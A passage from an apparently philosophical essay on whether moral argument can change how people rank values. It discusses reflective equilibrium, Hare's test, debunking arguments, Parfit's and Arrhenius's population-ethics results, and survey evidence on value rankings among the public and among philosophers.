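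Reflective equilibrium can fail to change a judgment that someone refuses to give up, because they can change their other views to fit it. A man with an unshakeable belief that random killing is a duty could end up with a coherent and monstrous view. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should work out where they diverged and ask whether they would still make the same choices. This may change someone's mind, or it may leave both people satisfied with their choices. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, reports that Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji think it is normally hard to dislodge a systematically worked-out position using considerations its holder accepts, which helps explain why both might remain satisfied. If so, the method should have more effect on people who have not worked out their views, presumably most people.

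### Hare's test and the fanatic

Hare wanted a check on principles that did not rely on intuitions about cases. He thought moral judgments have two logical features. They are universalizable, meaning that someone who judges two situations differently contradicts herself if she admits that they are alike in all their general features. They are also prescriptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that a person who sincerely thinks someone else ought to do something has an overriding desire for that other person to do it.

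Hare's best-known example, with names added, runs like this:

1. Adam owes Beth money, and Beth owes Carl money. The law allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned.
2. Beth is inclined to say that she ought to have Adam imprisoned.
3. If she says so, she must also accept that Carl ought to have her imprisoned, since her position towards Carl is just like Adam's towards her.
4. To accept this sincerely, she would have to want Carl to do it.
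5. She does not want Carl to do it, so she has to withdraw her judgment about Adam.

The argument relies only on the logic of "ought" and Beth's unwillingness to go to prison, so Beth and Adam do not need to share any values. It can therefore persuade people who rank liberty first for themselves but not for others.

Beth can resist the argument in several ways. She can have Adam imprisoned without claiming that she ought to, like the man in Foot's argument who stops using moral words. She can also reject the fourth step, because people often seem to believe sincerely that they ought to do things they don't want to do. Hare replied that such people are psychologically unable to act on their judgment, or are not using "ought" in its full sense. But many people who break a promise through laziness seem to fit neither description.

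Hare worried most about the fanatic. Philosophy Now's *RM Hare* gives his example of a sincere Nazi who thinks that all Jews should be killed, and who passes the test because he accepts that he should be killed too if he turned out to be Jewish. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) contrasts people's interests with the ideals that a fanatic pursues at their expense, and uses a liberal's case against fascism to show how far moral reasoning can go. Such fanatics may be rare. If Taylor is right that Nazis usually defended murder with false claims about their victims, most of them were not relying on the principle alone.

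Even if fanatics are rare, they show that passing the test is not evidence that a ranking is right. Daniel may sincerely accept that if he were dying in pain and begging for death, a doctor should refuse to help him. Ruth may accept that a doctor should respect her request to die, even if she would have changed her mind a month later. Both pass the test and still disagree. Passing shows that they are sincere and consistent, which is also true of a fanatic.

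In an autobiographical essay published after his death, Hare described a dream in which he stood on a mountain top, pleased to have achieved his ambition of finding a way to answer moral questions rationally. Then the mist cleared, and he saw the graves of all the other philosophers who had thought they had done the same.

### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument starts from the origin of a belief:

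1. Some cause led a person to hold the belief.
2. That cause would have led her to hold it whether or not it was true.
3. She has no other good reason to hold it.
4. So she should give it up, or at least be less confident.

The belief may still be true. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but once she learns that the clock has stopped, she should look at another one.

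Peter Singer uses an argument of this kind against the judgment that the bystander must not push the man off the bridge. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2001 that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered pushing someone than when they considered diverting the trolley. Singer suggests that our ancestors evolved a strong emotional response to violence at close quarters, but not to killing by diverting a trolley, which became possible only in the last century or two. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing has been possible for a million years or for two hundred. If he is right, people should trust the judgment about the bridge less, and rankings that place individual rights above saving more lives lose some of their support.

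Singer's argument depends on brain scans and on the moral premise that the age of a method of killing is irrelevant. Few people would deny that premise, but someone could say that they are responding to something else, such as the use of a man's body as a tool. The scans do not show which explanation is correct. Anyone who uses reflective equilibrium can also treat Singer's argument as one more background theory and revise her judgments if it convinces her.

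Other debunking arguments target all moral beliefs at once. Darwin wrote that if people were raised in the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If evolution shaped moral beliefs and moral truth played no part, people might hold the same beliefs whatever the truth was. The argument is a serious problem for moral realists, but it cannot change the order of anyone's values, because it undermines Ruth's ranking as much as Daniel's. To change a ranking, a debunking argument has to weaken the case for one value more than the case for another.

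Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, criticises a version of the general argument that relies on imagined disagreement. In this version, creatures with a different evolutionary history would disagree with us, so we should lower our confidence as we would if we found that an epistemic peer (someone as well placed as we are to judge the question) disagreed. Klenk answers that if the creatures' history was close to ours, they would not disagree with us about all moral matters. If it was very different, as in Darwin's example, they would not be our peers. This reply does not affect Singer's narrower argument, which does not appeal to imagined disagreement.

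Ruth might say that Daniel puts life first only because of his religious upbringing. Daniel can reply that she puts autonomy first only because she grew up in a society that prizes choice. Each can then look for reasons that do not depend on how they grew up, and if neither finds any, both should be less confident. The argument is more useful when the suspicious cause affects only one side. If a man starts to put autonomy first when an aunt whose house he will inherit asks to die, he has a reason to distrust himself that Ruth does not have.

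### Parfit's mere addition

An argument can also show that several attractive principles are inconsistent with one another. The most famous example, from Parfit, concerns populations of different sizes. In this version, a life with welfare above 0 is worth living.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 100 and 1 million at 10 | 110 million | 55 |
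| B | 2 million at 60 | 120 million | 60 |

1. A+ is no worse than A. It contains the same well-off people, along with others whose lives are worth living, and we can suppose that the extra people harm nobody.
2. B is better than A+. It has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality.
3. So A is not better than B. If it were, A would also be better than A+, because B is better than A+. That would contradict the first step.

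Many people accept the first two steps and still think that A is better than B. They have to change their minds about something. We can continue the argument by adding 2 million people at 6 to B and comparing the result with 4 million people at 36. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by 40%. After ten rounds there are 1,024 million people with welfare of about 0.6.

This leads towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes Parfit's formulation.

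Repeating the steps does not guarantee the conclusion if some populations are incomparable, because "no worse than" does not always carry over from one step to the next. In Chang's example, the ordinary legal career is no worse than the philosophical one, which is no worse than the legal career with a higher salary, but the ordinary legal career is worse than the better-paid one. A single large addition avoids this problem. Adding 999 million people at 1 to A gives a total of 1,099 million. A population of 1,000 million people at 1.2 has a higher total (1,200 million), a higher average and perfect equality. By the same three steps, A is not better than this second population.

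Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, lists four claims that conflict: mere addition does not make things worse, a population with higher average welfare and more equality is better than another of the same size, "better than" is transitive, and the repugnant conclusion is false. We have to reject at least one, and each choice has a drawback.

Average utilitarians, who rank populations by average welfare, reject the first claim. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) notes that this blocks the argument at its first step, since A+ has a lower average than A. But their view also implies that adding people with welfare of 90 to A makes things worse, and that if everyone in the world were in agony at −100, adding people at −90 would make things better.

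Others accept the repugnant conclusion. An online essay, *Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, supports this with a debunking argument that attributes people's resistance to scope insensitivity, the failure of our feelings to grow in proportion to large numbers. The essay says it should be possible to prove this but does not provide the proof. A critic could answer that she understands how many lives there would be and objects to how poor they are.

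### One of Arrhenius's theorems

Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion still faces a theorem that Arrhenius (2011) proves in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, because the theorem does not assume the conclusion is false. It uses a condition that is close to denying a worse result, which he calls the very repugnant conclusion. For example, one population might have a million people at welfare 100, and another a million at −100 plus 201 million at 1. The totals are 100 million and 101 million, so total utilitarianism ranks the second population higher, despite its million terrible lives.

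The theorem has five conditions, which in plain terms are:

- **Egalitarian Dominance:** If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** There is some number of people for whom a rise from barely positive to very high welfare matters at least as much as a slight gain for one other person, however badly off.
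- **Non-Elitism:** Raising enough worse-off people to a level just below that of one better-off person can make up for lowering her to that level too.
- **Weak Non-Sadism:** There is some number of people at some level of suffering such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
- **Weak Quality Addition:** Whatever population exists already, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

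Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all five. The last part of the proof uses four populations:

- P has many excellent lives and some terrible ones.
- Q has fewer excellent lives, and everyone else has a life barely worth living.
- R is much larger, and everyone in it has a life barely worth living.
- S is the same size as R, and everyone in it is slightly worse off than the people in R.

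Applied repeatedly, Non-Extreme Priority implies that P is at least as good as Q. Weak Quality Addition and Non-Extreme Priority together imply that Q is at least as good as R. Egalitarian Dominance implies that R is better than S. So P is better than S.

But the other two conditions make S at least as good as P, so P cannot be better than S. By Weak Non-Sadism, it is at least as good to replace the terrible lives in P with a great many lives barely worth living. By Non-Elitism, it is then at least as good to lower the excellent lives to just above that level while slightly raising many of the others, which produces S.

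The theorem needs very little information about welfare, only ordinal comparisons between people. The ranking of populations does not have to be complete, but the theorem does assume that "at least as good as" is transitive. Arrhenius reports that giving up transitivity does not help much, because he can restate such theorems in terms of what a person ought to choose, and the result is then a situation in which every available act is wrong.

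Some philosophers also avoid the theorem's conclusion by denying its assumption that a finite series of slight steps connects every pair of welfare levels. Without that assumption, a theory can give the best lives lexical priority over lives barely worth living. The forum author elliottthornley (2021) argues in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* that similar theorems apply once choices involve risk. In the discussion of that work, Dean Spears urged people to stop assuming that a satisfactory theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion. Knutsson instead denies that some people's happiness can make up for the suffering of others, which is a reason to reject Non-Extreme Priority when the one badly off person is suffering.

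Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. His theorem shows that the five conditions cannot all be true, but not which one to give up. This does not prove that one ranking is right, but it should still change what people believe. Someone who is certain of the theorem cannot reasonably have a credence above 0.8 in every condition, because the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. If she began with a credence of 0.95 in each, she has to become less confident in at least one. She will probably start with the condition that seems weakest to her, and other people may start with a different one.

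### Mapping the costs

Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, thinks moral philosophers are well placed to help other people by working out such unwelcome consequences. He distinguishes strong moral experts, who know which moral theory is correct and can draw true conclusions from it, from weak moral experts, who know several theories that might be correct and can work out what follows from each. He claims only weak expertise for philosophers. Even if some of them did have the correct theory, he argues, nobody could reliably tell which ones.

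On his account, philosophers publish their arguments, and members of the public compare "baskets of theories and implications" in their own search for reflective equilibrium. Someone who hears that total utilitarianism leads to the repugnant conclusion may make the common mistake of rejecting it at once, then reconsider when she learns that its rivals have implications she finds just as bad. Philosophers can help her without sharing her values, because she can treat an argument as support for a theory or as a reason to reject it.

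Mintz-Woo does not expect everyone to agree, since people may give different weights to the same drawbacks. He tries to assume as little as possible about what philosophers know, so his account could appeal even to someone who thinks debate cannot show which ranking is right. But a person who gives up a ranking after learning what it implies has changed their ranking in response to an argument. Someone who still says that debate cannot bear on rankings has to explain why this is not a counterexample.

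The researcher Richard Ngo questions whether people need to pick a theory from these baskets at all. He defends what he calls moral indefinability, the view that no ethical theory both gives acceptable answers to every dilemma and is as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as philosophers would like. His main reason is that moral intuitions evolved under conflicting pressures to help people coordinate in small groups, so we should not expect them to fit together when we apply them to billions of people. Many people respond to the conflict by giving up an intuition, but Ngo would sometimes give up the demand for a tidy theory instead, and accept one that is silent on some questions, vague, or limited in scope by a somewhat arbitrary boundary.

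In Parfit's case, someone could accept that adding happy people does not make things worse when the numbers are small, and still think that a vast population with lives barely worth living is a poor outcome. She would have to stop somewhere in the ten rounds, perhaps without a good reason for choosing the sixth over the seventh. Ngo thinks this may be less bad than the alternatives. It may also matter little in practice. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* raises the possibility that, given the facts about climate change, every theory of population ethics supports the same policy.

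Arrhenius's theorem already allows an incomplete ranking, so leaving some questions unanswered does not avoid it. Ngo would have to say that at least one of the five conditions holds only in certain cases. That is easier to accept if moral claims are like tastes, since nobody expects a simple theory of which foods a person enjoys. A moral realist can agree that our intuitions are a poor guide to enormous populations, but will still think there is a right answer that people have not found.

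## Whether people really rank values differently

Arguments like Arrhenius's theorem can lead people to change how they rank values, but how much anyone would have to change to reach agreement depends on how much their rankings differ at the start. The fourth premise of the argument that moral debate is unproductive is that people rank values differently. Psychologists and political scientists have collected evidence on this for more than fifty years.

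### Asking people to put values in order

The American social psychologist Milton Rokeach published a well-known ranking survey in 1973. Respondents rank 18 goals in life, including freedom, equality, salvation and a comfortable life, in order of importance "to YOU, as guiding principles in YOUR life". They then do the same with 18 ways of behaving, such as being honest, brave or obedient.

Hardly any two people will put 18 values in the same order, so what matters is how much their lists differ and where. Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker noted in 1993 that people may also have different things in mind when they rank the same word. If Ruth puts freedom first because she is thinking of patients, and Daniel puts it tenth because he is thinking of free markets, they may not disagree about anything.

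The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a theory of values that many later surveys use. In *Understanding values* (2022), he writes that a person's values form "an ordered system of priorities". The European Social Survey (2023) gives much the same definition and applies it to cultures as well as individuals. Most acts affect several values at once, and on Schwartz's account people are guided by the trade-off among them, which is closer to weighting than to lexical priority. He also thinks people are rarely aware of their values until an act would serve one at the expense of another.

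### A similar order in most nations

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average rankings from 63 nations. They sampled adults from 13 nations, about 14,000 school teachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 college students from 54. People rated over fifty specific values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi averaged these ratings into scores for ten broad values.

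| Value | Main concern | Adults | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people, and nature | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
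| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | Status and control over others | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Benevolence came first and power last in all three sets of samples. To see how closely each nation followed the general pattern, Schwartz and Bardi correlated its scores with the average for the other nations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.92 for the adults, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students, and 83% of all samples reached at least 0.80.

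The main exceptions were the black African samples and the students from Fiji and the Philippines, who on average put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Ugandan students had the lowest correlation, at 0.57. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that conformity matters more to people who grow up in large households with little privacy, but they also found the data from several of these samples unreliable. Some adult samples were also narrow. The Chinese sample consisted of factory workers in Shanghai, and the South African sample consisted of employed white people in Midrand.

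Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that the order is shared because it reflects what groups need to function. Benevolence supports cooperation within families and other close groups, while the pursuit of power often harms people and disrupts cooperation. If they are right, people everywhere have some reason to teach their children similar priorities.

Value rankings can correlate highly and still differ in ways that matter. American students' values correlated at 0.89 with those of the other student samples, yet the Americans ranked achievement second, hedonism third and universalism seventh. In the average for all students, achievement came fourth, hedonism seventh and universalism third. Much of the agreement between nations is about which values rank lowest, and few moral disputes are about whether power matters more than benevolence. Disputes about surveillance or immigration are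 more likely to involve conflicts between self-direction, universalism and security, whose average ratings among the adults did not differ significantly.

The correlations also compare averages, and two groups' averages can agree perfectly even when people within each group disagree. Suppose that in each of two towns, 55% of people share Ruth's ranking (autonomy, relief of suffering, life) and 45% share Daniel's, which is the reverse. The average position of autonomy is then 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 = 1.9. Relief of suffering averages 2.0 and life 2.1, so both towns put autonomy first on average and the correlation between them is 1. Yet two people picked at random from either town have about an even chance of holding opposite rankings.

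Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that individuals within a society differ a great deal. Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, also reports that individuals differ substantially even though most groups have similar averages. Researchers using two rounds of European survey data have since argued that averages are too crude, and that a culture is better described by how many people hold each set of priorities.

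The World Values Survey, which has polled people in almost 100 countries since 1981, emphasizes differences between nations more. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to place societies on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. The two scales account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on ten indicators. This is compatible with Schwartz and Bardi's results, because countries can differ in how much they value tradition even if nearly all of them rank it low. A country's position on the scales is also an average, so it doesn't show how much people within the country differ.

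### Whether people have a ranking to report

Ranking surveys require people to put values in order, whether or not they had an order in mind before. In *Measuring Value Choices* (2011), the political scientist William Jacoby tests whether such orders reflect how people think. He doubts that most people keep a complete ranking in their heads, and suggests that they choose between values two at a time and that a ranking summarises these choices. If so, people should make the same choice when asked again, and their choices should be transitive.

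Jacoby used the 2006 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an internet survey of American adults. Before that year's election, 812 people answered a full set of questions about freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. They saw the values three at a time, in all ten possible combinations, and picked the most and least important in each group. Every pair of values came up three times, so Jacoby could check whether each person always preferred the same value in a pair.

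Nobody gave the same answer all three times for all ten pairs, but 83.5% of people did so for at least five. Someone answering at random would do so for two or three pairs on average. Jacoby then took each person's majority choice for each pair and found that about 70% of people had fully transitive choices. If coin tosses had decided the ten choices, only about 12% of people would have had transitive choices. A 2005 survey with a similar set of values found a higher share, almost 88%.

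After the election, 652 people also ranked the values directly. The median correlation between a person's ranking and their earlier choices was 0.70, but 12% of people had a negative correlation, and six people's rankings almost reversed their earlier choices. Few people can have reversed their values within a few weeks, and Jacoby thinks these cases are probably mostly measurement error. He judges that rankings work well for most people but calls for more research before anyone concludes that people hold orderly sets of values.

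The errors matter for another result from the same survey, reported by Jacoby (2014) in *Is There a Culture War?*. When 775 people ranked seven values, the original five plus individualism and patriotism, they produced 623 different orders. Freedom was the most popular value, but only 26% of people put it first and 9% put it last. Every value appeared in every position on a substantial number of lists. Jacoby takes this as strong evidence that Americans are divided over fundamental principles.

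The number of different orders is weaker evidence of real disagreement than it looks. Seven values allow 5,040 orders, and if 775 people chose among them at random, they would produce about 718 different ones. People with no settled ranking would therefore have looked even more divided. Better evidence that many of the differences are real is that they correlate with political views, which random answers would not do. In the 2011 analysis, people's rankings of the original five values accounted for 36% of the variation in where they placed themselves on a 100-point scale from liberal to conservative. For each additional value that people ranked below morality, they placed themselves almost 10 points closer to the conservative end, on average.

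How researchers ask the question also affects how much disagreement they find. Other scholars think talk of a culture war is exaggerated. One of them, Wayne Baker, used the World Values Survey to argue that Americans agree on fundamental principles. Jacoby replies that much of this research asks people to rate one value at a time. Individualism gets about the same ratings as other values, but when people have to choose between values, a third put it last. This fits Perelman's view that people can share values but disagree about which to sacrifice.

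### Priorities in one's own life

Rokeach and Schwartz asked people what guides their own lives, not what is right. Someone can put an exciting life near the top of her list without thinking that other people ought to seek excitement, or that a doctor should consider excitement when a patient asks to die. If her brother puts family security first, they will live differently, but neither has to think the other is making a moral mistake.

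Similar personal priorities do not guarantee moral agreement either. Two people who both put benevolence first may disagree about abortion, because benevolence covers the welfare of people one is close to and leaves open who counts. Ruth might have priorities like Daniel's for her own life, and want every possible treatment if she were dying, but still think that a doctor may help someone else die if that person wants to.

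Jacoby's survey comes closer to ethics, because it introduced the values as "important for our society". But it listed morality as one of those values, and defined it as living by what most people agree are the rules of decent behaviour. The 13% who put morality last presumably didn't mean that right and wrong matter least. They may have valued freedom more than conventional standards, and thought this was the morally better view.

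The World Values Survey also asks people how often acts such as euthanasia can be justified, on a scale from never to always. Their answers show their verdicts but not the rankings behind them. Someone may answer "never" because she puts life first, or because she expects relatives to pressure the sick. None of these surveys asks people to rank autonomy, relief of suffering and the protection of life by how much each should count in a doctor's decisions. The evidence that people have different priorities for their own lives is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they rank moral considerations differently.

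### Mackie's argument from relativity

Philosophers who appeal to moral disagreement have relied more on anthropology and history than on surveys. J. L. Mackie's argument from relativity runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral codes vary between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. Variation alone proves nothing, because scientists disagree too.
3. Scientists disagree because they form hypotheses on inadequate evidence.
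4. Moral codes vary because they reflect different ways of life. This explains the variation better than the idea that people perceive objective values, mostly very badly.
5. So we have reason to doubt that there are objective values.

The last step doesn't follow, because explaining moral disagreement by people's ways of life leaves open whether moral facts exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the argument supports a weaker claim, that we can explain moral variation without assuming any moral facts. This claim does little to weaken realism, since realists would hardly expect disagreement to support their view. The challenge to realism would be stronger if the same theory also explained why people have come to agree about some things, such as the wrongness of slavery, because some realists cite this agreement as evidence for moral facts.

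Mackie's explanation also leaves open whether people rank values differently. A society's way of life includes its circumstances, and people with the same values may need different rules in different circumstances. One society might accept polygamy and another reject it because their conditions differ, even though both care equally about the welfare of spouses and children. Mackie noticed this possibility but played it down. Ruling it out in a particular case requires finding people who agree about the circumstances and the likely effects of an act but still judge it differently.

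### Brandt and the Hopi

Richard Brandt, the philosopher who had criticised Stevenson's account of reasons, tried to find such a case. He did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona and published the results in *Hopi Ethics* in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and the adults Brandt spoke to did not object. He thought most white Americans would consider this wrong. He asked whether the Hopi believed that animals feel no pain, or that they are compensated after death, and found that they believed neither. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had different basic attitudes to the suffering of animals.

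Michele Moody-Adams criticised this conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). To show that two groups disagree about basic values, a researcher has to show that they understand the act in the same way. Brandt had ruled out a few beliefs that might explain the difference, but people's understanding of an act can depend on many others, and an outsider may not know which to ask about. She also objected to treating a culture as if it had a single moral view. Its members disagree with one another, so the researcher has to decide whose statements represent "the Hopi".

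Her objections are good reasons not to rely much on Brandt's study, but they do not show that the disagreement was about facts. Showing that would also require evidence about how each side understood the act. The contrast with white Americans was also less clear than it might seem, because many of them hunted for sport.

Later fieldwork has found moral differences that a ranking of values does not represent. People in Western studies usually judge harmful actions to be worse than harmful omissions, but Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser reported in 2010 that rural Maya in Mexico did not. In 2016, H. Clark Barrett and colleagues found that societies vary in how much they excuse accidental harm. Two people could rank life in the same place and still disagree about omissions, and that disagreement could matter a great deal in a dispute about assisted dying, where people often distinguish between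 killing a patient and letting her die.

### The culture of honor

The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They argued that the South has a culture of honor, in which people accept harsh responses even to minor insults. Many of the region's early European settlers came from herding communities, such as those in Scotland, where a man with a reputation for violent retaliation was less likely to have his cattle stolen.

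Cohen and Nisbett sent employers around the United States a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man. The victim had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and had challenged him to a fight. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. A similar letter from an applicant who had stolen cars produced no such difference, so the southern employers were not simply more forgiving of crime.

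The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that this difference between northerners and southerners is a plausible example of radical disagreement. It does not seem to come from either side's ignorance of some fact or bad reasoning. They make this claim tentatively, and critics have offered other explanations. One, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people on either side may not have reflected enough on their moral beliefs. Cohen and Nisbett did not ask participants to work through the implications of their attitudes to insults and check whether these fitted their other judgments, so the data cannot show whether the difference would survive reflective equilibrium.

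Factual beliefs may also matter more than Doris and his colleagues allow. A man who believes that letting one insult pass will invite worse ones has a reason to retaliate regardless of how highly he ranks honor. In a herding community with no police, he might well have been right. If southerners still approve of retaliation where it no longer protects anyone, the difference looks more like one of values. But Cohen and Nisbett's account of how that approval arose then gives southerners a reason to question it.

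Even if the disagreement is radical, it may not be about ranking. A northerner and a southerner could both rank life above honor but disagree about how serious an insult must be to partly excuse a killing. On a weighting view, their weights would differ in size but not in order.

### Same aim, limited reasoning

People who share a moral aim and know the same facts may still disagree because nobody can think everything through. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, propose a model of this. An agent has to decide how many people, groups and relationships to consider separately, which they call breadth, and how many steps ahead to trace the consequences, which they call depth. With breadth b and depth H, the cost of reasoning in their simplest model is

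Cost = αb + βbHᵖ

Here α, β and p are constants, and the total cannot exceed the agent's budget. Suppose all three constants are 1 and the budget is 100. Someone who considers 10 people and relationships can look 9 steps ahead, because 10 + 10 × 9 = 100. Someone who considers 50 can look only one step ahead.

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate this with a moderator who wants to reduce polarization in a group of five people: two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. The moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. The table shows the total welfare each policy seems to produce, depending on how far ahead the moderator looks. Numbers closer to zero are better.

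| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction all three people, while one who looks ten steps ahead will sanction only the extremists. They measure welfare the same way, but the first moderator's calculation stops before most of the backlash arrives. Limited breadth can cause the same mistake. If a moderator treats the extremists and the connector as a single group, she has to sanction all of them or none.

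This could explain part of the dispute about assisted dying. Ruth may have thought hard about one patient and her doctor, while Daniel has thought less deeply about more people, including patients who would feel pressure to ask for death. Each could learn from the other without changing how they rank their values. Researchers who surveyed only their verdicts could easily mistake this for a difference in values.

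The model shows that such disagreements are possible, but not how common they are, because it assumes that everyone has the same measure of welfare. Kanwal and colleagues accept that people can also disagree about welfare. They go further and treat ethical theories as different ways of using limited resources, but their model seems to count against this view. Their version of utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, while their version of contractualism judges an act by how the worst-off person fares. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 1, and another gives them 4 and 4. The utilitarian prefers the first and the contractualist the second, and they would still disagree after unlimited reasoning.

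## Which moral disputes have been settled and which have not

Some moral disputes have ended, but utilitarians and contractualists still disagree, and they would continue to disagree even after unlimited reasoning. The argument that moral debate is unproductive uses lasting disputes like this one, in its fifth premise, as evidence that debate cannot show one ranking of values to be better than another. How well these disputes support that claim depends on why they have lasted when others have ended.

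### Surveys of philosophers

Moral philosophers have had more time than most people to hear the arguments, so if debate leads to agreement anywhere, it should be among them. The best evidence about what philosophers in general believe comes from the PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers have run twice. In 2009 they sent thirty questions to the members of 99 leading departments, and 931 people (about 47%) answered. In 2020 they sent up to a hundred questions to 7,685 philosophers in more countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

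One question was which kind of ethical theory people favour. Deontologists, unlike consequentialists, hold that duties and rights limit what a person may do to bring about good results. To measure change, Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 answers with those from 100 similar departments in 2020. They also looked separately at people who answered in both years.

| Theory favoured (%) | Departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
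|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Other answers | 32.3 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 36.8 |

No theory comes close to a majority, and none gained support across the departments. "Other answers" include combinations of theories, which were easier to choose in 2020, so the questionnaire may explain part of that row's growth. These figures show no sign that the dispute is being settled, though eleven years is a short time in such an old dispute.

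These theories are not rankings of values, since two deontologists could rank life and autonomy in opposite orders. A question about political philosophy comes closer to measuring how people rank values, because its options differ mainly in which value they emphasise. In the full 2020 sample, 44% favoured egalitarianism, 27% communitarianism and 13% libertarianism, with some people choosing more than one.

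Chalmers draws on the 2009 results in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). He thinks philosophy obviously makes progress, but less than mathematics and the natural sciences do. He measures progress by how far a field has converged on the truth about its big questions, which for philosophy include whether there is a god and what the fundamental principles of morality are. His argument has two premises:

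1. Philosophers have converged on answers to their big questions less than scientists have on theirs.
2. If so, philosophers have also converged less on true answers, because agreement in science is at least as likely to be agreement on the truth.
3. So philosophers have converged less on the truth.

To support the first premise, Chalmers points out that the leading answer to 23 of the 30 questions in 2009 had less than 60% support. He also compares two old lists of problems. The mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems in 1900, and by Chalmers's count in 2014, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and Chalmers says there is no universal agreement on any of its problems.

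Russell's book is mostly about knowledge and reality, so it is weak evidence about ethics. Chalmers himself allows that some moral questions may have been settled, such as whether all people are equal. He adds that philosophers are especially good at agreeing that a particular view is false. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) reports no convergence on the big questions, although professional philosophers' output has grown over the long term. It also cites several more optimistic writers.

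### Agreement about practical questions

Philosophers agree much more about some practical questions. In the 2020 survey, 82% of those who answered thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 13% thought it impermissible. Seventy-five percent thought capital punishment impermissible, and 18% thought it permissible. They were almost evenly divided about eating meat, which 48% accepted and 45% rejected. Bourget and Chalmers did not ask these questions in 2009, so the answers do not show whether agreement is growing.

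The philosopher Mark Boespflug published two more detailed surveys in 2025 to test the common assumption that ethicists disagree widely and in roughly equal numbers. For the first, he recruited people through popular philosophy blogs and counted only the 364 respondents with a doctorate or master's degree in philosophy. About nine in ten of them worked in some area of ethics. The respondents split almost evenly on normative theory and were also divided about what justifies punishment.

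On many practical questions, however, one side had a large majority. Of those who took a side, 91% thought abortion should generally be legal in the first trimester, 82.5% in the second and 51% in the third, so how settled the dispute is depends on the stage of pregnancy. Among respondents who specialised in assisted dying or claimed competence in it, 78% of those who took a side thought Ruth's verdict, that a doctor may help a patient die, is generally right.

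These percentages make agreement look greater than it is because they leave out people who were unsure. If 60 people say yes, 15 say no and 25 are unsure, 80% of those who take a side say yes. On assisted dying, respondents could also answer "it depends", which may be the most sensible answer for someone like Ruth, who would want to know about depression and family pressure. Some of the first survey's questions were only about the law, and a person can consistently think abortion is wrong but should be legal.

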